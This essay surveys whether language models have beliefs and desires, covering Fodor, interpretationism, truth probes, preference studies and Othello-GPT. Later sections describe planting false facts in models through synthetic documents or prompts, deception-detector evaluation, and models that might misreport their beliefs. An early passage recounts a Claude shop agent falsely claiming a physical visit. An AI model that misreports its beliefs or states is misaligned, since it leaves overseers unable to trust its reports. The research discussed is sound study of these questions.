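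The third condition, also Fodor's, is that the representations lead to behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence for this is more mixed. Othello-GPT could find legal moves even on boards that no real game could produce, but other researchers found that it partly relied on many separate rules of thumb. Some language models that had learned that A is B could not produce the reverse, that B is A, which is the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds never have. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this condition comes in degrees, and that there may be no exact point at which a system's reasoning is close enough to ours.

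Structural theories, the source of the fourth condition, require the relations between inner states to mirror the relations between the things they represent. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, a few examples that matched names for reds with the numbers computers use to specify colours. It could then match names for blues with their numbers, which suggests that it had learned how the two groups of colours are related.

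The last condition is that a selective process, such as evolution, gave the states the function of tracking something. A toad has cells that respond to small, dark, moving things because toads with such cells caught more flies. Training also keeps what works, but it selects for predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's inner states can still have the function of tracking the world, and not only words, because tracking the world can be a means of predicting words, just as tracking small dark things is a means of getting fed. This is convincing for Othello-GPT, because we know that it uses the state of the board to predict moves. For a chatbot, researchers would have to show this separately for each subject.

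### Cats, words and an octopus

Fodor's theory of meaning raises a further problem for models that learn only from text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats affect such a model indirectly, by causing people to write about them. But Fodor required more than a causal chain. He held that a symbol means "dog" and not "fox" because foxes would not set it off if dogs did not. In a text-only model, cats can affect the inner state associated with "cat" only through words, but the word "cat" would set off that state even if the word had no connection with cats. By Fodor's rule, then, the state seems to mean the word and not the animal.

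A similar problem arises for people, since cats affect us only through light, sound and so on. A natural answer is that no single pattern of light causes all our thoughts about cats. The same answer may work for language models. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, so no single word causes every activation of those features. Many current models also take images as input, which further weakens the objection.

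Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry about text with a story. A very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, though it has never seen an island. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would not understand the description. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent, but they point out that it might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

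### From representing to believing

A language model could represent something without believing it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representations best explain some of what the models do, and that in some key cases the models cannot be mere look-up tables, like the one in Ned Block's conversation machine. But it leaves open whether any of these representations are beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an inner state must meet to count as a belief, and allows that models may have no such states. To have beliefs, a model may also need a way to mark which of its representations it takes to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no full answer on whether models do this.

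Some philosophers find representationalism about belief attractive but think it is too early to apply it to language models. They argue that neither probes nor interventions have yet found the right sort of representations in the most advanced models. For now, they neither accept nor deny that models have such representations, and they suggest how researchers could keep looking for them. This caution seems reasonable. Othello-GPT is a small model that plays one game, and although its record of the board helps it find legal moves, it is hard to say what desires it has.

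Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether models have beliefs, and that researchers should start from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about looking inside, and think representationalists will have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity but much less evidence about its behaviour than they have for humans. In practice it is hard to study internal activity and behaviour separately. For example, Li and colleagues could say that a pattern inside a model stood for the board only because changing the pattern changed the model's moves in a way that made sense.

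### Beliefs in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents clearly meet Fodor's conditions for belief. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and stores its observations, plans and goals as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file that begins with a short biography in English, and the program adds sentences about what the inhabitant observes. A language model picks out the entries that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, whose biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited its neighbours, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers.

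The argument, which relies on Fodor's three conditions for a science of belief and desire, goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if it has states that can be true or satisfied, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of folk psychology.
2. The sentences in the agent's file can be true, or can describe a goal that the agent may achieve.
3. These sentences affect what the agent does.
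4. We can predict the agent by assuming that it will pursue its stored goals in the light of its stored observations.
5. So the agent has beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude of such agents that "their language of thought is English!"

The second premise is true, but it is also true of a shopping list. The words on a list have meaning because people use them to express their thoughts, whereas Fodor wanted inner symbols to have meaning without a reader to supply it. The English in the agent's file may mean something only to Park and his colleagues. If it also means something to the agent, that must be because of how the language model responds to it, which again raises the question of what the model's own states represent.

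The third premise is also less helpful than it looks. The toy program that dials 911 only compares shapes, so "XQ7" would work as well as "HELP COMES". But if someone replaced "party" with "XQ7" throughout the agent's file, the model could not plan an XQ7 unless it could infer from the other sentences what one was, because the effect of a sentence about a party depends on what the model has learned about parties from other text. The file is therefore more like a note than like Fodor's belief box, and most of what Fodor wanted to explain happens in the note's reader.

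A defender could answer that a note can be a belief. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued this in 1998 with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum. They held that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. But Otto can read his notes, and he wants to see an exhibition. The comparison fails unless the language model has something like this ability and desire, and if it does, the case for belief depends on the model at least as much as on the agent's file.

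One advantage of the file is that a programmer can delete one sentence without touching the others, so the entries are separate in the way Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought folk psychology requires beliefs to be. We could also test how much the sentences matter by changing the date of the party in the file and seeing whether the agent changes its invitations. But the agent also acts on much that is not in the file, such as the fact that guests need to know when a party starts.

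Some philosophers reject the first premise. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role it plays in human psychology, including details that only experiments reveal. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, mentions Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's theory that repetition tends to strengthen beliefs and that people find evidence against their beliefs unpleasant. Language models probably do not meet these conditions. Critics of psychofunctionalism answer that it would also imply that intelligent aliens have no beliefs if their minds work differently from ours.

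### The model or the character

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well, so they do not need to find anything in particular inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, which examines the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written. They think that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human writing. But they see a difficulty when a model seems to use a new name for a new thing, since the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its meaning. Interpretationists can explain this simply, by saying that the model intends to refer to the thing.

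It is not obvious whose behaviour we should interpret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain who thinks the earth is flat. The captain refuses to sail west in case the ship goes over the edge. The user then says "Stop playing", asks what shape the earth is, and gets the answer that it is round. There are at least three candidates for the believer:

| Candidate | What we would say about it | Difficulty |
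|---|---|---|
| The captain | It believes the earth is flat and wants to save the ship | This does not explain why the captain vanishes on request |
| The chatbot in this one conversation | It believes the earth is round and wants to play along | Each new conversation may bring a new believer |
| The model in all its conversations | It believes the earth is round and wants to do what users ask | Perhaps no one set of desires fits them all |

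Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that people treat a chatbot's behaviour as role play. We can then use folk psychology to predict the character it plays without taking the character's beliefs literally, as we do with characters in a novel. They did not claim to settle whether there is a mind behind the role. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses a stronger view, that there is only role play and no mental states, and objects that role play normally requires a player. When an actor's character sounds angry, it is because the actor really intends to sound angry. Shanahan and colleagues recognised this difficulty, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also cites an unpublished manuscript on it by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

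One reply is that the model combines pieces of human writing, so the real players are the people who wrote them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares this to a Surrealist game in which people take turns writing a story, each seeing only the end of the previous contribution. The comparison fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than it fits an assistant that keeps the same manner while it searches the web, takes in new information and works with other programs. But training could also produce a stable manner without any player behind it. An interpretationist would say that if the pattern of behaviour is stable and explains enough, there is no further question about a player, whereas Fodor would want to know what produces the pattern.

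Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires, because a small change in wording can lead to very different behaviour. They suggest two responses, which correspond to the last two rows of the table. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the chatbot may have one lasting desire, such as pleasing the user, and some of its contradictory answers may be lies.

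The second suggestion risks making the ascription empty. If a chatbot agrees with two users who contradict each other, we can say that it wants to please both, and if it disagrees with one of them, we can say that it wants to please that user by being honest. To avoid this, we would have to specify in advance when a chatbot that wants to please will disagree. The suggestion about separate agents is easier to test, because we can infer what a chatbot wants from the first half of a conversation and use that to predict the second half.

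Interpretationists also need behaviour that is rich enough to interpret. Programs that write software now provide more of it than games or chat did. They divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to say that such a program believes there is a bug in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, for three reasons:

- The user sets the program's goal.
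- The program usually starts each session without any memory of the last.
- Its behaviour may come from several competing influences, including different stages of training and the user's instructions, with no clear order among them.

The first reason seems weak, because an employee who carries out her manager's instructions still wants to finish the job. The second concerns only how long the beliefs last, and some systems keep notes between sessions. The third matters more, because an interpretationist needs to find a fairly coherent set of desires in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models are disposed to act as believers do.

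### "It only predicts words"

People who deny that language models have any mental states often say that a model only predicts the next word. This argument assumes that we can fully describe what a model does as arithmetic that predicts words, and that a system has no beliefs if a full description of it leaves them out. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* rejects the second assumption, using David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. Descriptions of all three can be true of the same system, as with Pylyshyn's three levels. A full description of a person's neurons would also leave out beliefs, so the second assumption would imply that people have none. Churchland might welcome that conclusion, but most people who make the argument about language models would not.

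Another version starts from how developers train the models. In 2021 Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", because training rewards them for continuing text plausibly and not for understanding it. This version assumes that a system can acquire only what its training directly rewards, which is doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that someone who had to predict the words of a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. Developers also train chatbots further, on people's judgements of which answers are good.

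The models may still only imitate, by storing an enormous number of answers and adapting them slightly. Researchers have ruled this out in some cases. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT without any games that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, and it did equally well on those games later. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it got every sum it had trained on right but did badly on new ones. After much more training it learned a general method, and then lost the parts that had stored answers. These results show that training on examples can lead to more than imitation, but both networks had only one task, so the results don't show how often this happens in a chatbot.

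The objection that a chatbot is only imitating people is strongest when the chatbot talks about itself, because its training text is full of people writing "I think" and "I feel". In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a vending machine in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Nothing else the system could do involved a blazer, so even an interpretationist has little reason to say it believed it owned one.

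In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues compare our sense that there is a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the view that language models have beliefs and desires, had argued that this sense soon fades when people talk to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, but not when they talk to a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression is poor evidence of a mind, but the Othello experiments do not depend on anybody's impression. They also do not claim that every ascription is mistaken.

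The premise that models lack intentions also appears in a dispute about whether their outputs have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, it does not follow that the models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who reads French aloud without knowing the language. We may doubt that she means anything by the sentences, but she has plenty of beliefs.

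### A modest case for belief and desire

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, put the burden of proof on the sceptics. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life without meeting, you would be sure the pen-pal had a mind. Stevan Harnad has argued that it would be arbitrary to change your view just because you learned the pen-pal was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues infer that we should ascribe a mind to something that behaves as though it had one, unless we find a special reason not to.

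Grzankowski and colleagues consider two kinds of reason. The first is that a model's abilities are not robust. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that he has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model fails when somebody slightly changes a task, perhaps it never had the ability. They reply that a single failure may have another cause. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive words in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem may be more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make mistakes of this kind. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the question should have named Noah.

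This reply is sound, but it could excuse any failure, as in the umbrella case, unless we can check each excuse separately. The excuse about "strawberry" is a good one if the model counts correctly when there are spaces between the letters.

The second kind of reason concerns the causes of the behaviour. Sceptics explain it without mental states, for example by appealing to training on human text. Grzankowski and colleagues think such explanations weaken the case for a mind but don't defeat it. They do seem to weaken the comparison with the pen-pal, because we have no such explanation of why a human stranger writes sensible letters. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that ordinary practice gives us some reason to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, but that we should be much more careful about ascribing conscious experience.

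*Three frameworks for AI mentality* reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing "shallow" mental concepts from "deep" ones. A deep concept such as nausea depends on how the body or brain produces the state, while a shallow one such as belief depends mostly on broad patterns of behaviour. The article considers views of language models as mindless machines, as mere role players and as minimal cognitive agents. It favours the third view, that models may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

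On one view, belief has several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely it figures in reasoning. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often show little interest in where the real one has gone, so their state resembles belief in only some ways. A chess program's information about the board has no use outside the game, while a language model can combine information on almost any subject. This view makes it easier to describe a system that is unlike both a person and a chess program. Fodor would probably complain that it leaves out what he most wanted to know, whether the same kind of mechanism is at work in each.

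### Belief and consciousness

Most of these authors think something could have beliefs without being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism does not require consciousness, and they make no claims about whether language models have it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine meeting advanced aliens and being able to tell from their behavior that they had beliefs and desires, while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Psychologists also routinely speak of unconscious motives and biases.

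Searle did tie belief to consciousness. He held that only a conscious being can have states that are really about anything, and that an unconscious belief counts as mental because it could become conscious. Someone who agrees with him will not accept that the aliens have beliefs until she knows more about them.

On Eric Schwitzgebel's less strict view, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and some of these dispositions are to have conscious experiences. A machine that had all the dispositions except those would be a borderline case of belief. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. If that theory is right and language agents feel nothing, the party planner in Smallville might have believed that its neighbours were coming on Valentine's Day, but it could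 not have wanted them to come.

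## Whether belief-desire generalisations hold of language models

We can find out whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a language model helps us predict what it will do, even if philosophers never agree on what it takes to believe something. Suppose a chatbot planning a visitor's long weekend mentions that the museum is closed on Mondays and schedules it for Sunday. We might say that the chatbot believes the museum is closed on Mondays and wants her to see the paintings. But if it had scheduled the museum for Monday, we could also have explained that, by saying that it had lost track of the date or didn't care whether she got in.

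The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues in a blog post that, to avoid this, we have to start from some standard of what a rational agent in that position ought to believe and do.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the chatbot might go like this:

1. Ask it about the museum's opening hours in several ways, watch what it recommends to a few visitors, and ascribe beliefs and desires on that basis.
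2. Write down what these imply about tasks it has not done yet, such as planning a trip for someone who is in the city only on a Monday.
3. Predict the same tasks by a method that does not mention beliefs or desires, for example by assuming that the chatbot will copy the most common published itinerary.
4. Run the tasks and count which method did better.

This answers the charge of emptiness because, unlike the man at the next desk in the umbrella case, we ascribe the beliefs first and may not change them afterwards. If the chatbot sends the Monday visitor to a closed museum, we must count that as a failure. We can allow for exceptions only if we say in advance when to expect them.

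The third step is necessary because a prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to belief, as with the telephone company's table of digits. Tasks where the two methods give different predictions are the most informative. Even a clear success for belief-desire prediction would not satisfy Fodor, but it would show that the ascriptions were not empty.

### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

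The closest thing to this test for belief is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. The newest models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

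For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen questions in separate prompts, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision. If a model acts on a single degree of belief, its answers should be consistent with one another. The table shows the answers to expect if it thinks a patient has a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease.

| Question | Answer that fits a 15 per cent belief |
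|---|---|
| Should he have a test, if we test everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance? | Yes |
| The same, with a limit of 20 per cent? | No |
| Would you accept a bet that wins 9 points if he has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't? | Yes, since 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 |
| The same, if it wins only 4 points? | No, since 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 |

Smolin and Wilder inferred one number between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. A single number could encode any behaviour at all if the link between the number and the answers were complicated enough, so they kept the link simple. For decisions, they used this formula:

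log-odds of saying yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the inferred belief

Here *a* and *b* are fixed for each question, and *b* must be positive, so a higher inferred belief always makes a "yes" more likely. This restriction serves the same purpose as Wilder's standard of rationality. Neither more complicated links nor a second number for each case improved the predictions.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models. When a model had answered two cases differently, the predictions ranked them correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Some of these also chose to act only at higher probabilities when the question was about a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The strongest model largely lacked this tendency.

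Smolin and Wilder also predicted answers in an area, or to a type of question, that they had not used to fit the formula. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models. This is impressive because a rule that held only for the original area or type of question would not help predict answers to the new ones.

Smolin and Wilder compared their success only with guessing and with the average answer to each question, which is too weak a comparison for a fair test. A stronger baseline would predict each decision directly from the patient's profile, perhaps using a rule such as "It recommends a test for anyone over 65 with high blood pressure." If that predicted decisions about new patients equally well, the inferred belief would add little in the medical cases, though it would still have the advantage of applying in other areas.

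A model might also give a probability that has little to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in four medical tasks. A doctor, for example, might say that two patients each have a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but treat only one of them. If the patients she treats turn out to be ill more often than untreated patients she gave the same probability, she knew something that her stated probability left out.

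The researchers asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations and checked both against the patients' true conditions. All the models they tested were like this doctor to some extent. For Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model from Meta, using its diagnosis as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15 per cent on average. For GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, the reduction was about 5 per cent.

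The models' stated probabilities also often broke the rules of probability. For example, if 40 per cent of patients smoke, and the risk is 30 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for everyone else, the overall risk must be 18 per cent. People break these rules too, so the violations are weak evidence that the models have no beliefs. Yamin and colleagues add that their tests could not rule out a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

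### Probing for truth

If we can't always rely on a model's answers, perhaps we can find its beliefs in its internal activity. Researchers give the model many sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They record the numbers each sentence produces in one layer of the network and label each set "true" or "false". A simple probe for truth then learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The probe receives only these numbers, not the sentences, so if it also works on new sentences, the model's activity carries information about which ones are true.

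In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported success with probes trained on sentences without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes failed on negated sentences. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is the same for sentences without "not" but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could rely on the second number, and would then misclassify negated sentences.

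| Sentence | First number | Second number | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican (true) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary (false) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican (false) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary (true) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With these weights, the probe classifies both ordinary sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Weights of 1 and 0 would classify all four correctly, but training on ordinary sentences doesn't favour those weights. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, which have one direction of activity that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

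Accurate readings on one set of sentences are therefore not enough to identify a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for an internal state that represents belief:

- **Accuracy:** what the state marks as true should mostly be true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** the model's beliefs should fit together. The toy probe fails here, because it marks "China is bigger than the Vatican" and its negation as both true.
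- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should mark truth on different subjects, such as geography and cookery.
- **Use:** the state should guide what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone can't identify belief. Uniformity matters partly because, if a state marks which claims are true on every subject where we know the answers, we have some reason to trust it on subjects where we don't.

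The evidence is best for the first three standards. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clear pattern of activity for truth in large enough models, and it carried over between different sets of sentences. They could also make a model treat a false statement as true by changing this activity. But Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on use is unclear. A probe may also have picked up something other than truth that would give nearly the same readings, such as what most experts think.

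### Planting a false fact

Researchers can also study belief by training a model to hold a particular one. To make a model believe that a certain museum opens on Mondays, for example, they can have another model write thousands of news stories, guidebook entries and other documents that take this for granted, and then train the first model on them. This answers part of Rosenberg's complaint that we can't find out what someone believes without relying on the belief-desire generalisation, because the training gives us an independent reason to expect the belief. We can then check whether the model's behaviour fits.

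*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether models used planted facts in problems several steps removed from them, and whether they stood by those facts when challenged or asked to check their own reasoning. Models trained on documents often passed both tests, and did better than models whose weights researchers had edited to change a single fact. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were often easy to dislodge. This is roughly what we would expect of beliefs, since it is easier to persuade a person that a museum has changed its hours than that stones fall upwards.

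The models were less like people in how they acquired these facts. *Believe It or Not* found that training worked best if the documents agreed with each other and stated the fact directly. How realistic the documents looked mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. People usually trust a museum's own website more than a rumour, though they sometimes remember a claim and forget where they heard it. So a model may use a belief much as a person would and still not follow the folk generalisations about how people form beliefs.

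*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same result without training a new model for each fact. It trained models to treat the contents of a special part of the prompt as true. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the false fact, but under repeated challenge these models gave up the fact more easily than models trained on thousands of documents about it. Repeated challenge can therefore reveal differences between models that might give the same answer at first.

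### Choosing between a parrot and property rights

Testing for desires is harder because we usually can't plant one and then check for it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences by giving 23 language models pairs of possible outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

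They first checked for cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

They then tried to describe each model's choices by giving every outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

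P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has an average value of 1 and the bicycle 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values of this kind to some of a model's choices and used them to predict its other choices. It covered seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, which are among the newest that researchers have tested for preferences. On average, 94.4 per cent of the predictions were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

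This rules out random choice, but the researchers inferred the preferences from one set of "A or B" questions and used them to predict answers to other questions of the same kind. A model could rank countries consistently just because its training text describes some more warmly than others. To count as desires, the preferences should also affect what the model does to get what it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this and found a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

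A forced choice may also produce a preference that was not there before. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they liked two options equally or that it depended. When asked what they valued, individual models gave these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. The study also had the models choose in particular situations, to compare the values they stated with those they acted on. Some models stayed neutral in nearly all of these situations, which left no ranking to compare. Neutral answers are not clear evidence of indifference, since developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides. Still, how far a model seems to act on its stated preferences depends partly on how researchers ask about them.

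Many studies have found that a model's choices change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Combining answers from both orders can hide this. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent between them. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of preferences about stories, used several wordings and shuffled its list of options on every run. Shuffling keeps a fixed order from distorting the overall result, but it doesn't make the individual choices more stable.

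*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that inconsistent choices may come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

- parrot, holiday, bicycle
- holiday, bicycle, parrot
- bicycle, parrot, holiday

Overall, the model will choose the parrot over the holiday two times in three, the holiday over the bicycle two times in three, and the bicycle over the parrot two times in three. These choices form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. With enough rankings we could fit any set of choices, so the suggestion is worth taking seriously only if it also predicts choices that researchers have held back.

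A more demanding design would infer a model's preferences from one kind of task and check whether they hold in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing preferences inferred from strategic games with those from standard economic choice tasks. It also allows for occasional lapses, in which the model chooses at random. A fixed lapse rate is much better than an open-ended "other things being equal" clause because it limits how many failures we can excuse.

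Even if a chatbot chose consistently across different tasks, that would be only part of what we normally mean by desire. Friedman and Duede discuss a longer list of signs, which Cappelen and Dever use to defend their view that language models have desires. For example, people tend to notice information relevant to what they want. We could test this by putting a notice about a strike at the museum in a long document and asking the chatbot to summarise a different part. If the chatbot wants the visitor to see the paintings, it should mention the strike.

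### Changing one's mind and changing character

These experiments work only if a model's beliefs and desires stay the same while researchers vary the questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to doubt this stability. They told Google's model Gemini, in its instructions, that it was a different model, Qwen. It was then very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise, although convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

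Smith and colleagues also gave Gemini less plausible roles from a published test of honesty. When they said it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. They concluded that the first instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the later ones had only given it a part to play.

This suggests some ways to distinguish a change of mind from a change of character. Take the chatbot that played a sea captain who thinks the earth is flat.

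| What the user does | If the chatbot has changed its mind | If it has changed character |
|---|---|---|
| Tells it to stop playing | It still says the earth is flat | It says the earth is round |
| Shows the captain photographs of the earth from space | It may give up the belief | It may call them fakes, if that suits the captain |
| Asks for help with a real flight round the world | It warns that no such flight is possible | It suggests a route |

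No single test is decisive. A chatbot might keep playing the captain after the user tells it to stop because it always obeys its original instructions. Smith and colleagues rejected this explanation for the Qwen case because Gemini did not persist in other roles in the same way. Gemini may also have had good reason to change its mind. A model has little evidence beyond its training about which model it is, so believing its instructions makes some sense.

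Smith and colleagues mention two further difficulties. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat and to avoid being eaten, so we can often work out what it believes from what it does, but with a language model we may have to guess its beliefs and desires at the same time. The second difficulty is that when a person says one thing and does another, we usually treat what she does as better evidence of what she believes, and we have no such evidence for a chatbot that only talks.

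Some changes extend beyond talk. As Friedman and Duede describe, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This looks more like a change of mind than a change of wording, but models could also shift in both ways by adopting a new character.

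Smolin and Wilder investigated how much a model's opinion depends on the conversation it is in. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. So we should probably ascribe some beliefs to the model in all its conversations and others only to the chatbot in one conversation.

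### Looking inside first or watching first

David Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would describe what goes on in an AI system in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. One of its aims is to produce a running log of all the system's relevant beliefs and desires. With such a log, we could check whether a chatbot had changed its mind or was playing a part without having to infer this from its answers.

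Friedman and Duede argue that the tools for looking inside models can't yet tell beliefs from similar states, such as what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may take it for granted that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. This acceptance guides her work much as a belief would, and a probe for truth might well give the same reading for both. To tell which it is, we would have to see whether she still treats him as innocent outside court, for instance when he asks to look after her savings. Similarly, we can find out whether a model believes something only by changing the situation and the stakes and seeing what it does.

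A probe's results also depend on what researchers look for. With the Othello model, testing whether a square was black or white gave very different results from testing whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

Even an accurate reading of a model's internal activity may be hard to interpret. Suppose the activity shows that a model writing a couplet is preparing to end the second line with "hat" but is also keeping "cat" available. One philosopher took evidence like this as a sign that the model is not committed to "hat" as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend to do something often keep a second plan in reserve. We could decide between these interpretations by watching what the model does when something stops it from using "hat".

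They are probably right that we need behaviour to check what an internal reading means. But behaviour alone may not be enough, since a model that consistently misreported its beliefs could pass Yamin and colleagues' tests. An internal reading might help then, if researchers had first checked it against behaviour in cases where the model had no reason to mislead. Chalmers intends his programme to interpret both behaviour and mechanisms, so the disagreement is largely about where to start and how far to trust current tools.

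Friedman and Duede also argue that we can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether they have beliefs. Duede and others found that when language models make things up, their answers tend to read more like stories. A user could therefore treat a story-like answer as a warning sign, whatever the model believes. A fair test of belief-based predictions needs a rival method like this one. Researchers could compare how well story-likeness and the model's stated confidence predict which answers are false.
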